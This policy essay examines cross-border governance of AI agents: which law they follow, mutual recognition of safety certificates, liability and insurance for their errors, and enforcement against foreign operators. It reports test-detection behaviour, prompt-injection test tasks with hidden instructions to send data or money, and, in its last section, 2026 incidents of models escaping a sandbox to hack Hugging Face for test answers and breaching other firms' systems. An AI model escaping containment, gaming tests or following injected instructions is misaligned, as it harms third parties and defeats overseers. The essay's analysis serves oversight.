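A law-following agent that acts in several countries must determine which country's law to follow. The law of the user's country may not protect people elsewhere. Following the law of every country an action affects would protect them better, but the agent often cannot determine which countries those are.

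Following the strictest of these laws would sometimes be wrong. Many countries make it a crime to insult the head of state. A Portuguese newspaper's agent that obeyed the strictest law that might apply might refuse to send readers abroad an article criticising a foreign king. Censorship in one country would then affect what people in others could read.

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi have proposed "treaty-following" AI as a way for states to agree on the rules. States would write or choose a treaty, and developers would build agents that refuse to break it, whatever their users want. An agent would then have one text to follow instead of 200 national laws.

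The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime could be a starting point, since it requires its parties, of which there are about 80, to make hacking a crime. But it defines hacking as access "without right", and national law often determines who has that right. States would also need someone to settle disputes over a treaty's meaning, or a Chinese and an American developer could train their agents on different readings of the same text.

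For acts that no treaty covers, the register could record a default law for each agent. Ships similarly follow the flag state's law at sea but must also obey local law in port. The agent in the example might follow Delaware law by default, and German law whenever it bound a German firm. Operators would choose their default law along with their register, so host states would have to insist that agents also follow local law.

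## Whether one country can trust another's tests of an AI agent

A German firm can use a register to find out who runs an agent, but not whether the agent works properly. Under passports, shared approvals or a treaty on entry, another state would partly make that judgement, so Germany might have to rely on a certificate from an Irish or American body. Relying on it makes sense only if the certificate covers the agent that German firms deal with, and if a German tester would have reached much the same result.

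### What AI certificates exist

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells a high-risk system. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, Article 43 lets the provider do the check itself, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. An outside assessor, called a notified body, must take part mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices, or when it identifies people biometrically. Providers of biometric systems can still assess themselves if they fully apply the official European standards.

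A hiring agent could therefore carry the CE mark without anyone outside the company having tested it. A country outside the EU that recognised the mark would mostly be relying on the company's own assessment. The agent in the running example probably isn't high-risk, so it would have no mark.

The standards are also late. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which two honest assessors can interpret differently without standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to turn such phrases into criteria assessors can check, but they missed their original 2025 deadline. Their first draft for public consultation, on quality management, came out only in October 2025. Largely because of these delays, the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

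Article 39 of the Act lets an assessment body in another country do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the same or equivalent requirements. With such an agreement, an American laboratory could test a system against EU rules. None of the EU's existing agreements appears to cover the AI Act. The provision would matter little for hiring agents anyway, because they need no outside assessor.

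The AI certificate most easily accepted across borders is the one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 on how an organisation should manage AI. The standard covers matters such as who is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. A private certification body audits the organisation, normally issues a three-year certificate and returns every year for a shorter audit. A national accreditation body checks the certification body, and the accreditation bodies check each other under an international arrangement. For example, Schellman, a certification body accredited by the American body ANAB, issued Anthropic's certificate in January 2025.

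This network makes it fairly easy for a German business to check whether a certificate is genuine. But the certificate concerns the organisation, so a company could hold one and still sell an agent that cancels orders without asking. The arrangement also doesn't oblige any government to accept a certificate in place of its own requirements.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. In the running example, the audits might cover the Californian developer but probably not the Delaware company that turned its model into an agent. They would at least give a German authority an independent American assessment to read. How useful that assessment is will depend on whether the auditors test the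 models or mainly check that the developer follows its own safety framework.

### What happened when several countries tested agents together

Government AI institutes have been practising joint tests since 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presents as a proof of concept. The second, in early 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Its participants came from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission, but not from the United States, whose companies make most agents.

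One part of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in English, and then the same tasks in Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tools were simulations, so nobody could get hurt. There were three kinds of task:

- The user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. A safe agent would refuse.
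- The user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. A safe agent would ignore them and finish the task.
- The request was harmless but unclear or risky, such as emailing someone who shares a name with another contact. A safe agent would usually ask first.

The larger model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. Both models are now old, and Seah and colleagues were more interested in the method than in the scores. For mutual recognition, too, the problems they ran into matter more than the scores.

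An agent's score did not always show how safe it was. A safe agent could still fail if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate a tool, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The smaller model resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team thought this was because it was worse at following instructions in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, so a certificate based on such a result could become wrong.

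The assessors also disagreed. Two AI models graded the agents' work, and their verdicts differed from those of human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language. The AI graders were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI graders rated the request harmless. The human graders disagreed with each other too, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. That is partly a legal question, so two countries could answer it differently even if both tested well.

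Chance and faults in the test environment added further errors. In the hacking part of the exercise, two models made ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles. Each model solved about half of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, so a laboratory that tried each puzzle once could easily have got a different score if it repeated the test. The fraud and leakage results come from a single run. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong filename, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Overall, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

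### How many tests a certificate would need

Testing much more would solve some of these problems. Suppose an authority wants to certify that an agent asks before it cancels an order. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. An agent that passed all 156 tasks could still fail almost 2% of the time. To be reasonably confident that an agent fails less than 0.1% of the time, the authority would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

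Even that may not be enough for an agent that handles 500 orders a day, because one failure in 1,000 would mean a mistake every two days. But simulated tests are easy to run in large numbers, and software can check the log to see whether the agent asked, without an AI grader. Two countries could probably get matching results for a narrow rule like this. A rule such as "does not help with fraud" is much harder to certify, because somebody has to judge each case, and people can't do that by hand thousands of times for every agent.

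More tests don't help if the agent behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Seah and colleagues observed this at least seven times in English alone. One agent, asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number, complied but warned that such simulations should be used responsibly.

### What an outside reviewer can establish

Tests are only part of the evidence for a certificate, since an assessor also has to see how the company trains and monitors its systems. A recent review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how much an outsider can assess. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend.

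Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They were much less convinced by the evidence that the models had no harmful aims, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists several limitations, including that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

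The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the result, though it did neither. After seeing examples missing from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator with only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

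Better access helped METR assess Anthropic's models, but other people can't check METR's conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. In METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors.

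Catastrophic risk is far harder to assess than whether an agent asks before cancelling an order. But access to evidence would be a problem for ordinary agents too, because a deployer's incident records and a developer's training methods are also trade secrets. Unlike METR, governments can require a company to hand over the evidence and then share it with each other in confidence.

### When a change makes a result out of date

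A test result applies to the agent as it was on the day of the test. Suppose the Delaware company's agent passed its test and was certified in March. In April, the Californian developer updates the model. In May, the Delaware company adds a tool for editing orders. In June, the Portuguese owner tells the agent to keep the order list tidy, and it starts to cancel orders that look like duplicates. Three parties have changed the agent since it was certified, and any of the changes could have caused the fault.

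The AI Act deals with this through the concept of "substantial modification". Under Article 3, a change to a system already on the market is substantial if either of these is true:

1. the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems;
2. it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

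A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 25, whoever makes the change takes over the provider's duties. If a Portuguese business rebuilt a hiring agent so that it rejected applicants by itself instead of sorting their applications, the business might become responsible for the whole assessment.

The exception for planned changes is sensible, because without it every small correction would need a new assessment. But, like the rules on software updates to cars, it relies on the provider knowing in advance what a change will do, which is hard with a new model. The provider may not know that the model has changed if the developer updates it on the developer's own servers.

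Evidence on which changes matter is still thin. In the hacking tests, taking away one tool or rewording the agent's instructions did not significantly change how many puzzles it solved, although Seah and colleagues warn that bigger changes might. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, cut one of the two models' average score on a set of puzzles by about 39%, but the researchers identify one model as sensitive to temperature in their analysis and the other in their summary. These tests measured skill rather than safety, but they suggest that a certificate should record the settings as well as the model.

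If other countries are to rely on the certificate, it should probably also lapse automatically when any part of the approved design, including the settings, changes beyond stated limits. The German firm's software could then compare the certificate with the agent it was dealing with. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer would have to confirm the version.

### What the EU and the United States learned from their 1998 agreement

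The EU and the United States have already tried to trust each other's assessors. Their 1998 mutual recognition agreement, which covered six sectors, let a European body check a product against American rules before export, and an American body do the same for European rules. Neither side had to accept the other's rules. Article 39 of the AI Act takes the same approach.

| Sector | What happened | Probable reason |
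|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic interference (two sectors) | Recognition works | Laboratories measure against numerical limits, and the American regulator already used private certifiers |
| Recreational boats | Recognition works | The rules are technical and fairly narrow |
| Electrical safety | Recognition never took effect | The American workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories itself |
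| Medical devices | Recognition never became fully operational | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was not satisfied that enough European bodies were qualified |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Recognition stalled for more than 15 years, then worked | The FDA would not rely on European inspectors until it had assessed each country's authority |

Trade officials had negotiated the agreement, but the safety agencies had to carry it out. The FDA had good reason to be slow, because Congress would blame it, not a European inspector, if a dangerous medicine reached American patients. In electrical safety, American manufacturers had little to gain because they could already declare their own compliance in Europe, while European manufacturers needed an American-approved laboratory to sell in the United States.

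The medicine inspections are the most encouraging case for AI because inspectors have to judge how a factory is run, not just take measurements. A 2012 American law allowed the FDA to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014, FDA staff observed European authorities as they audited each other's inspectorates, and in 2017 the two sides arranged to exchange complete inspection reports, including trade secrets. The FDA recognised eight EU member states that November and all 28 by July 2019.

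AI regulators could copy these methods, but they would have less to build on. The FDA and its European counterparts had inspected factories for decades and already had similar manufacturing rules. The EU has few experienced assessors for AI agents, and no US federal agency certifies AI agents. Medicine factories also change slowly, whereas another country's agent tests would change several times during a five-year review.

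### Which countries could recognise AI certificates

The broadest comparison so far, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, covers 24 countries, from the United States and China to Ethiopia. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led it for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing decisions across borders.

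Even those seven may not be able to recognise an AI certificate, because the study scores all three abilities as one indicator. A country can reach the second-highest of five levels, which counts as relatively stable, without recognising anyone's certificates, if it has taken part in a joint investigation, has ruled on a foreign AI provider and has either a complaints procedure or market-access rules for foreign services. For the highest level, its accreditation body must also have joined an international recognition arrangement, but that arrangement need not cover AI. The study therefore does not show that any country is ready to accept another's AI certificates.

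It does suggest that many countries lack the means to issue good ones. Fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing, tests of whole systems and safety audits. Qiao and colleagues recommend that countries start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only gradually explore recognizing each other's results. This order seems right, given what the joint tests found.

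### What result would show that recognition is feasible

The joint exercise did not measure whether two countries would independently reach the same conclusion about an agent. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests, and the other participants mostly graded the results in their own languages. The UK, the EU and Australia each ran models in the hacking tests, but after running a common baseline, they each varied different settings.

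A better experiment would borrow from proficiency testing, in which many laboratories measure identical samples to see whether they agree. Authorities in, say, Germany, Japan and the United States would each receive the same 100 agents and the same written rule, for example that an agent must ask before cancelling an order. The organisers would first plant faults in 20 of the agents. Each authority would test all 100 twice, without seeing the others' results.

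Recognition would look feasible for that rule if the authorities found nearly all of the planted faults and disagreed with each other hardly more often than each disagreed with itself when it repeated a test. It would then make little difference which country did the testing. Agreement alone would prove little, because laboratories that passed every agent would agree perfectly, and European laboratories presumably agreed about Volkswagen's diesel cars, which were programmed to detect tests. Some of the planted faults should therefore appear only when the agent does not detect a test.

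The organisers should repeat the experiment six months later, after the agents have had their usual updates, and compare the results with incidents in real use. If certified agents failed about as often as uncertified ones, the certificates would be useless even if the laboratories agreed closely. If the authorities agreed on the tests for stopping and asking but not on those for fraud, states could recognise certificates for the first two only, much as the 1998 agreement worked for radios long before it worked for medicines.

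No laboratory experiment can show whether an authority would withdraw a domestic company's certificate because a foreign authority had found a fault. Italy would not act against Fiat when Germany complained, and the United States was slower than most countries to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. The most convincing evidence would be a few real cases in which an authority withdrew such a certificate within days, even though doing so somewhat harmed its own country's industry.

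## Who pays when the operator and the victim are in different countries

Certified agents will still make mistakes, and somebody then has to bear the loss. In the German firm's case, choice-of-law rules would probably lead a court to apply German law, but they don't determine how much, if anything, the firm would receive. According to Solicitors Journal, there is no known court case directly on harm by an AI agent. The best guides are therefore a few new laws and expert papers, and much older cases.

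### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs an AI system able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

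The directive also tries to give every victim somebody to claim from inside the EU:

1. The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component.
2. If either of them is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable too.
3. If there is no importer or representative, the company that stores, packs or ships the product is liable.
4. If the victim cannot identify any of these firms in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month.

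This chain works well for a toaster, because somebody has to bring it into the EU. If the Delaware company sells its agent from its own website, it may have no importer, warehouse or distributor there, and it probably has no EU representative either. The Californian developer of the model probably does have a representative, who could be liable if a defect in the model caused the harm. A victim might therefore find it easier to claim against the model's developer than against the company that built the agent.

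Victims also get help with proof. A court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but the case is too complex for the victim to prove it. The victim does not have to explain how the AI works.

But the directive covers only people, not companies, and only some kinds of loss: death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction of data that isn't used for work. It leaves out privacy violations and pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or damage. The German firm has no claim under the directive because it is a company and lost only money. The customers whose data went to India have no claim under it, though they may have one under the GDPR.

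The directive would help a customer who had to pay to recover private photographs that an agent had deleted. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies. But a customer whose agent booked the wrong €3,000 flight would get nothing under the directive.

It is not always clear what counts as a product. Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, describes a European Law Institute paper that gives three ways a digital service might fall under the directive, for instance because defective software runs in the background. Vos expects these distinctions to cause difficulty and even confusion.

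Many member states are also late in adopting the directive. In September, Baird (2026) counted only three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not submitted a bill to parliament, Januschewsky reports. Victims generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian victim would have to rely on the old law or seek compensation from the Austrian state.

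### English law

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and judges that Vos chairs, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Courts do not have to follow it but will probably take it seriously. It concludes that existing English law can deal with harm from AI, mainly through contract and, where there is no contract, negligence.

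Strict liability plays a small part. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers tangible goods, so it probably does not apply to software on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

The UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). An agent that handles orders might foreseeably cancel the wrong ones, so this exception would not help the Delaware company much. The Californian developer is better protected, because A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UKJT's view that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses of it. A&O Shearman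 calls companies like the Delaware one the "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to others but unable to recover the cost from the developer.

A more basic problem for a victim like the German firm is that English courts rarely award compensation in negligence for pure economic loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the victim. This rule long predates AI and still applies, despite the UKJT's confidence in existing law.

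### Singapore

IMDA's working group also thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. It noted that the type of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but the way it happens does not. If a company's trading agent steals from other users' accounts, the company may not have foreseen the theft, but it should have foreseen that a trading agent could lose people money. On that view, the Delaware company could not defend itself by saying that nobody expected the agent to cancel these particular orders.

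Singapore's courts also apply the same basic test to pure economic loss as to injury, so the firm's claim would not fail just because its loss was financial. The firm would still have to show a close enough relationship with the Delaware company, and IMDA's lawyers doubted that strangers have one.

Singapore's strict product liability is narrow and does not cover losses from AI. The group disagreed about extending it. Supporters wanted to spare victims a dispute over whether the training, the design or the instructions had caused the harm. One option was to require a single company to pay first and let it recover the money from the others. Opponents worried about open-ended liability and thought it unfair to treat careful and careless companies alike.

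### California

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that someone else was partly to blame. The statute gives victims no new right to compensation.

California's courts also restrict claims for pure economic loss. In 2015, a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of residents to leave, and local businesses lost customers. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company in negligence, because they had no special relationship with it. The German firm's claim is a little stronger, since the agent acted directly on the firm's orders, but the firm would still have to establish such a relationship.

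### Who would owe the €40,000

If the cancelled orders were the Portuguese owner's own purchases of goods, the firm should be able to recover from the owner. Portugal and Germany have both joined the UN convention on international sales, under which a buyer who breaks a contract owes the seller's foreseeable losses, including lost profit, even if the buyer was not careless. The buyer is excused only if something beyond its control prevented performance, and software it chose to use is unlikely to qualify. Businesses often exclude the convention, but if these parties had done so, German contract law would presume the owner was at fault.

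If the agent got into the wrong account and cancelled other customers' orders, the firm would have to rely on tort law, because it has no contract with the owner or the Delaware company. German tort law protects life, health, property and similar rights against carelessness, but it generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. It also protects an established business against direct interference. German courts have applied this rule even to a single unsolicited advertising email, so the firm could argue that it covers the cancelled orders, but the argument might fail.

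The comparison looks like this if the victim is a firm in each place and the defendant is the Delaware company:

| Law | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Nothing | Companies cannot claim, and the loss is purely financial |
| German tort law | Uncertain, probably nothing | The firm must show direct interference with its business |
| English law | Probably nothing | A stranger can rarely recover pure economic loss |
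| Singapore law | Uncertain | Financial loss can count, but the relationship may be too distant |
| Californian law | Probably nothing | The firm needs a special relationship with the defendant |

The firm's difficulty in all of these systems is that it lost only money, and the agent's autonomy hardly matters. Courts have good reason to be cautious about such losses, because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money, as the gas leak did. But agents mostly deal with orders, bookings and payments, so this caution leaves much of the harm they are likely to do uncompensated.

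One of IMDA's suggestions for limiting strict liability, counting the "hops" between the agent and the victim, could also help here. The German firm is one hop away because the agent cancelled its orders. A supplier that then sold less to the German firm would be two hops away. A rule that compensated only one-hop losses would cover the €40,000 without making the Delaware company liable for losses further down the chain.

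### How the Green Card system pays victims of foreign drivers

Even a good legal claim is of little use if pursuing it costs more than the victim lost. Motor insurers solved much of this problem with the Green Card system, which a UN body recommended in 1949 and which has operated since 1953. It covers more than 40 countries, mostly in and around Europe, and motor insurers in each country fund a national bureau.

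If a Portuguese driver injures a cyclist in Germany, the system works as follows:

1. The cyclist claims from the German bureau, or from an insurer that handles claims for it.
2. The bureau applies German law and pays what a German driver's insurer would have owed.
3. It sends the bill to the driver's Portuguese insurer.
4. If that insurer does not pay within about two months, the bureau can demand the money from the Portuguese bureau, which has guaranteed the debt.

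The cyclist never has to sue in Portugal or deal with a Portuguese company. Drivers within the EU do not have to show a green card, because the number plate shows which country's bureau is responsible. That bureau has to reimburse the German one even if the car was uninsured. A country that neglects to check its drivers' insurance therefore pays for the resulting claims, whereas Cyprus did not pay for neglecting to oversee its brokers.

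The bureaux don't need to agree on how much an injury is worth, because each applies its own country's law. This makes the system easy to join, but it also limits what a similar system for AI agents could do. A German agent bureau that followed German tort law might have to reject the firm's €40,000 claim, so Germany would have to adopt something like the one-hop rule before the bureau could pay it.

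The costs would also be less evenly spread than in motor insurance. Most countries both send drivers abroad and receive foreign ones, so their bureaux all have reason to cooperate. American companies make most of the agents, so an American bureau would pay foreign bureaux far more than it collected from them. American insurers might join anyway if membership were a condition of selling agents in Europe.

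### Why passengers got a treaty and people on the ground did not

In aviation, states tried to harmonise the compensation itself, and they succeeded for passengers. The Montreal Convention of 1999, which has about 140 parties, sets two tiers of liability for death or injury on international flights. The limits are in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on several major currencies.

- Up to 151,880 SDR per passenger, a little over $200,000, the airline is liable without fault, although a court can reduce the award if the passenger was partly to blame.
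- Above that amount, the airline is also liable, without any cap, unless it proves that it was not negligent or that somebody else alone caused the harm.

The first limit has been at this level since 28 December 2024. States review it every five years for inflation. Separate caps of 6,303 SDR for a delayed passenger and 1,519 SDR for baggage also apply. An injured passenger can usually sue at home if the airline flies there.

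The Rome Convention of 1952 was much less successful. It made operators of foreign aircraft strictly liable for damage their aircraft caused on the ground, up to a limit based on the aircraft's weight. About 50 states joined, but the United States, Britain and Germany never did, and Canada and Australia later left.

States tried again in 2009 with two new conventions, one for ordinary accidents and one for attacks such as those of 11 September 2001. The first has two tiers like the Montreal Convention, and the second would create an international compensation fund. Each needs at least 35 ratifications, and neither has come into force.

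One reason for the difference is that passengers needed a common rule more than people on the ground did. Without a treaty, two passengers in neighbouring seats could get very different compensation for the same crash because they bought their tickets in different countries. A house under the flight path is in one country, whose courts and law can deal with a claim for damage to it.

Airlines gained a uniform rule and protection against punitive damages, and because passengers are their customers, they could add the cost of insurance to the fare. People on the ground buy nothing from the airline, and so few of them are harmed that they have almost no lobby.

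The Rome Convention would also have made some victims worse off. Its original cap for a death was about $33,000. Britain had held aircraft owners strictly liable for ground damage, without a cap, since 1920, so joining would have reduced its residents' rights. The 2009 talks began partly because insurers had cut their cover after the 2001 attacks, but it was available again by the time the texts were ready.

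The German firm never chose to deal with the Delaware company, just as people living under a flight path never chose to deal with the airline. A treaty protecting the users of agents would therefore probably be easier to negotiate than one protecting strangers, although strangers need it more. But states have more reason to agree on protecting strangers than they had in 1952, because agents are likely to harm strangers far more often than aircraft do, and it is harder to determine where that harm occurs. The Green Card system is the better model for a first step, because it protects strangers and leaves each country's law unchanged.

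### What an insurance scheme for agents would need

An insurance scheme for agents would first need a way to identify the insured party, as number plates do for cars. A register could do this by linking each agent to an operator and an insurer. If an agent has no identifier, a guarantee fund financed by a levy on every policy could pay the victim, as guarantee funds already do after hit-and-run accidents.

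Insurers also need to price the risk. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 agents each carry out 10,000 important actions a year, and one action in a million causes an insured loss, averaging €5,000. The insurer would expect 100 losses a year, costing €500,000 in total, so it would have to charge €50 per agent a year, plus its expenses and profit. If the losses were independent, there would rarely be more than 130 in a year.

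Agents that share a model do not fail independently. If a faulty update made 1% of these agents repeat the €40,000 mistake once, they would cause €4 million in losses, perhaps in one afternoon. That equals eight years of expected losses. The insurer would need reinsurance, caps on each claim and a limit on how many of its agents use the same model. It would also need incident data, which deployers mostly keep to themselves, so a duty to report incidents would help insurers as well as regulators.

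Finally, each state would need a bureau that can pay local victims and guarantee its own insurers' debts abroad. The bureau's payments could follow the two tiers of the Montreal Convention. For instance, operators might be strictly liable for one-hop losses up to €100,000 per victim, and liable above that unless they proved they had taken care. This would answer two of the objections from IMDA's working group, because strict liability would be capped and careful operators would have a defence above that limit.

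In the example, the German firm would send its bureau the cancellation notice and the agent's identifier. The bureau would pay the firm the €40,000 and bill the Delaware company's insurer. If the model was at fault, that insurer could try to recover the money from the Californian developer, but the German firm would not have to wait for the result.

### Whether insurers cover agents

Some insurers already cover AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in San Francisco, offers insurance for AI agents, along with a standard and audits.

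Other insurers want to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could bear a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from a single AI provider's mistake.

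Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, so an operator may not know whether it has cover until somebody makes a claim. Insurance also cannot replace a rule that makes somebody liable, because a liability policy covers only what the operator legally owes. If German law gives the firm no claim against the Delaware company, the company's insurer owes the firm nothing either.

### Whether strict liability would drive operators to lenient states

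Critics of strict liability can argue that operators would move elsewhere. IMDA's working group raised a related concern that open-ended liability might deter companies from entering some markets.

An operator would rarely benefit from moving its head office, because in Europe the applicable law usually depends on where the damage occurs. Strict liability may lead some companies to avoid the German market, but the EU has had it for ordinary products since 1985, and foreign manufacturers still sell there. A cap on liability would also make the cost easier to predict. Vos argues that businesses prefer legal systems that are clear about liability, which suggests that states can compete on clarity as well as leniency. But businesses choose a law mainly for their contracts, and a victim with no contract, like the German firm, has no say in that choice.

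The more serious danger is that operators would put their agents into companies with almost no assets. There is some evidence that liability has this effect. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that American firms' efforts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An agent company needs less equipment than a chemical firm, so it could close after a large claim and reopen elsewhere within days.

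Oil tankers raised the same problem, since many belong to companies that own a single ship and register it under a flag of convenience. A 1969 convention on oil pollution made tanker owners strictly liable up to a cap. Ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance, and member states must check this when a tanker enters their ports, whatever its flag. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, so the owner's place of registration and lack of assets matter much less. States could similarly require insurance for every agent that makes payments or cancels orders on their territory. An operator would then gain little by moving to a lenient state, unless nobody checked that its agents were insured before they did business.

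## Whether a court or regulator can reach an operator abroad

A compensation scheme like the Green Card system would spare victims from pursuing a foreign company, but none exists for agents. Victims and regulators still have to find the operator, get evidence from it and make it pay or stop. In 2026, several AI models broke into other organisations' systems, and the official response has been the first large test of how well states can do this.

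### The breaches of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off safety filters for the test and confined the models to an environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how the models left that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

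The Institute for Law & AI's article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident. Others ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Other companies besides OpenAI have lost control of a model. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models had breached the systems of three companies since April, and that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a security test. Meta blamed a mistake by the outside firm that ran the test.

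### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so American authorities could use their ordinary powers. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that the states also told the company to preserve everything related to the hack. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

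Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue, but on 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's new ban on blaming the AI itself. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

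California's attorney general filed a broader case on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI's practices are unfair competition and a public nuisance, and he wants a court to make the company change them and give up any resulting profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

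In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $200,000, though it could count differently, for instance by the number of people misled. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

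California also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even the company's home state struggled to get the facts, and a foreign regulator would have fewer ways to compel disclosure.

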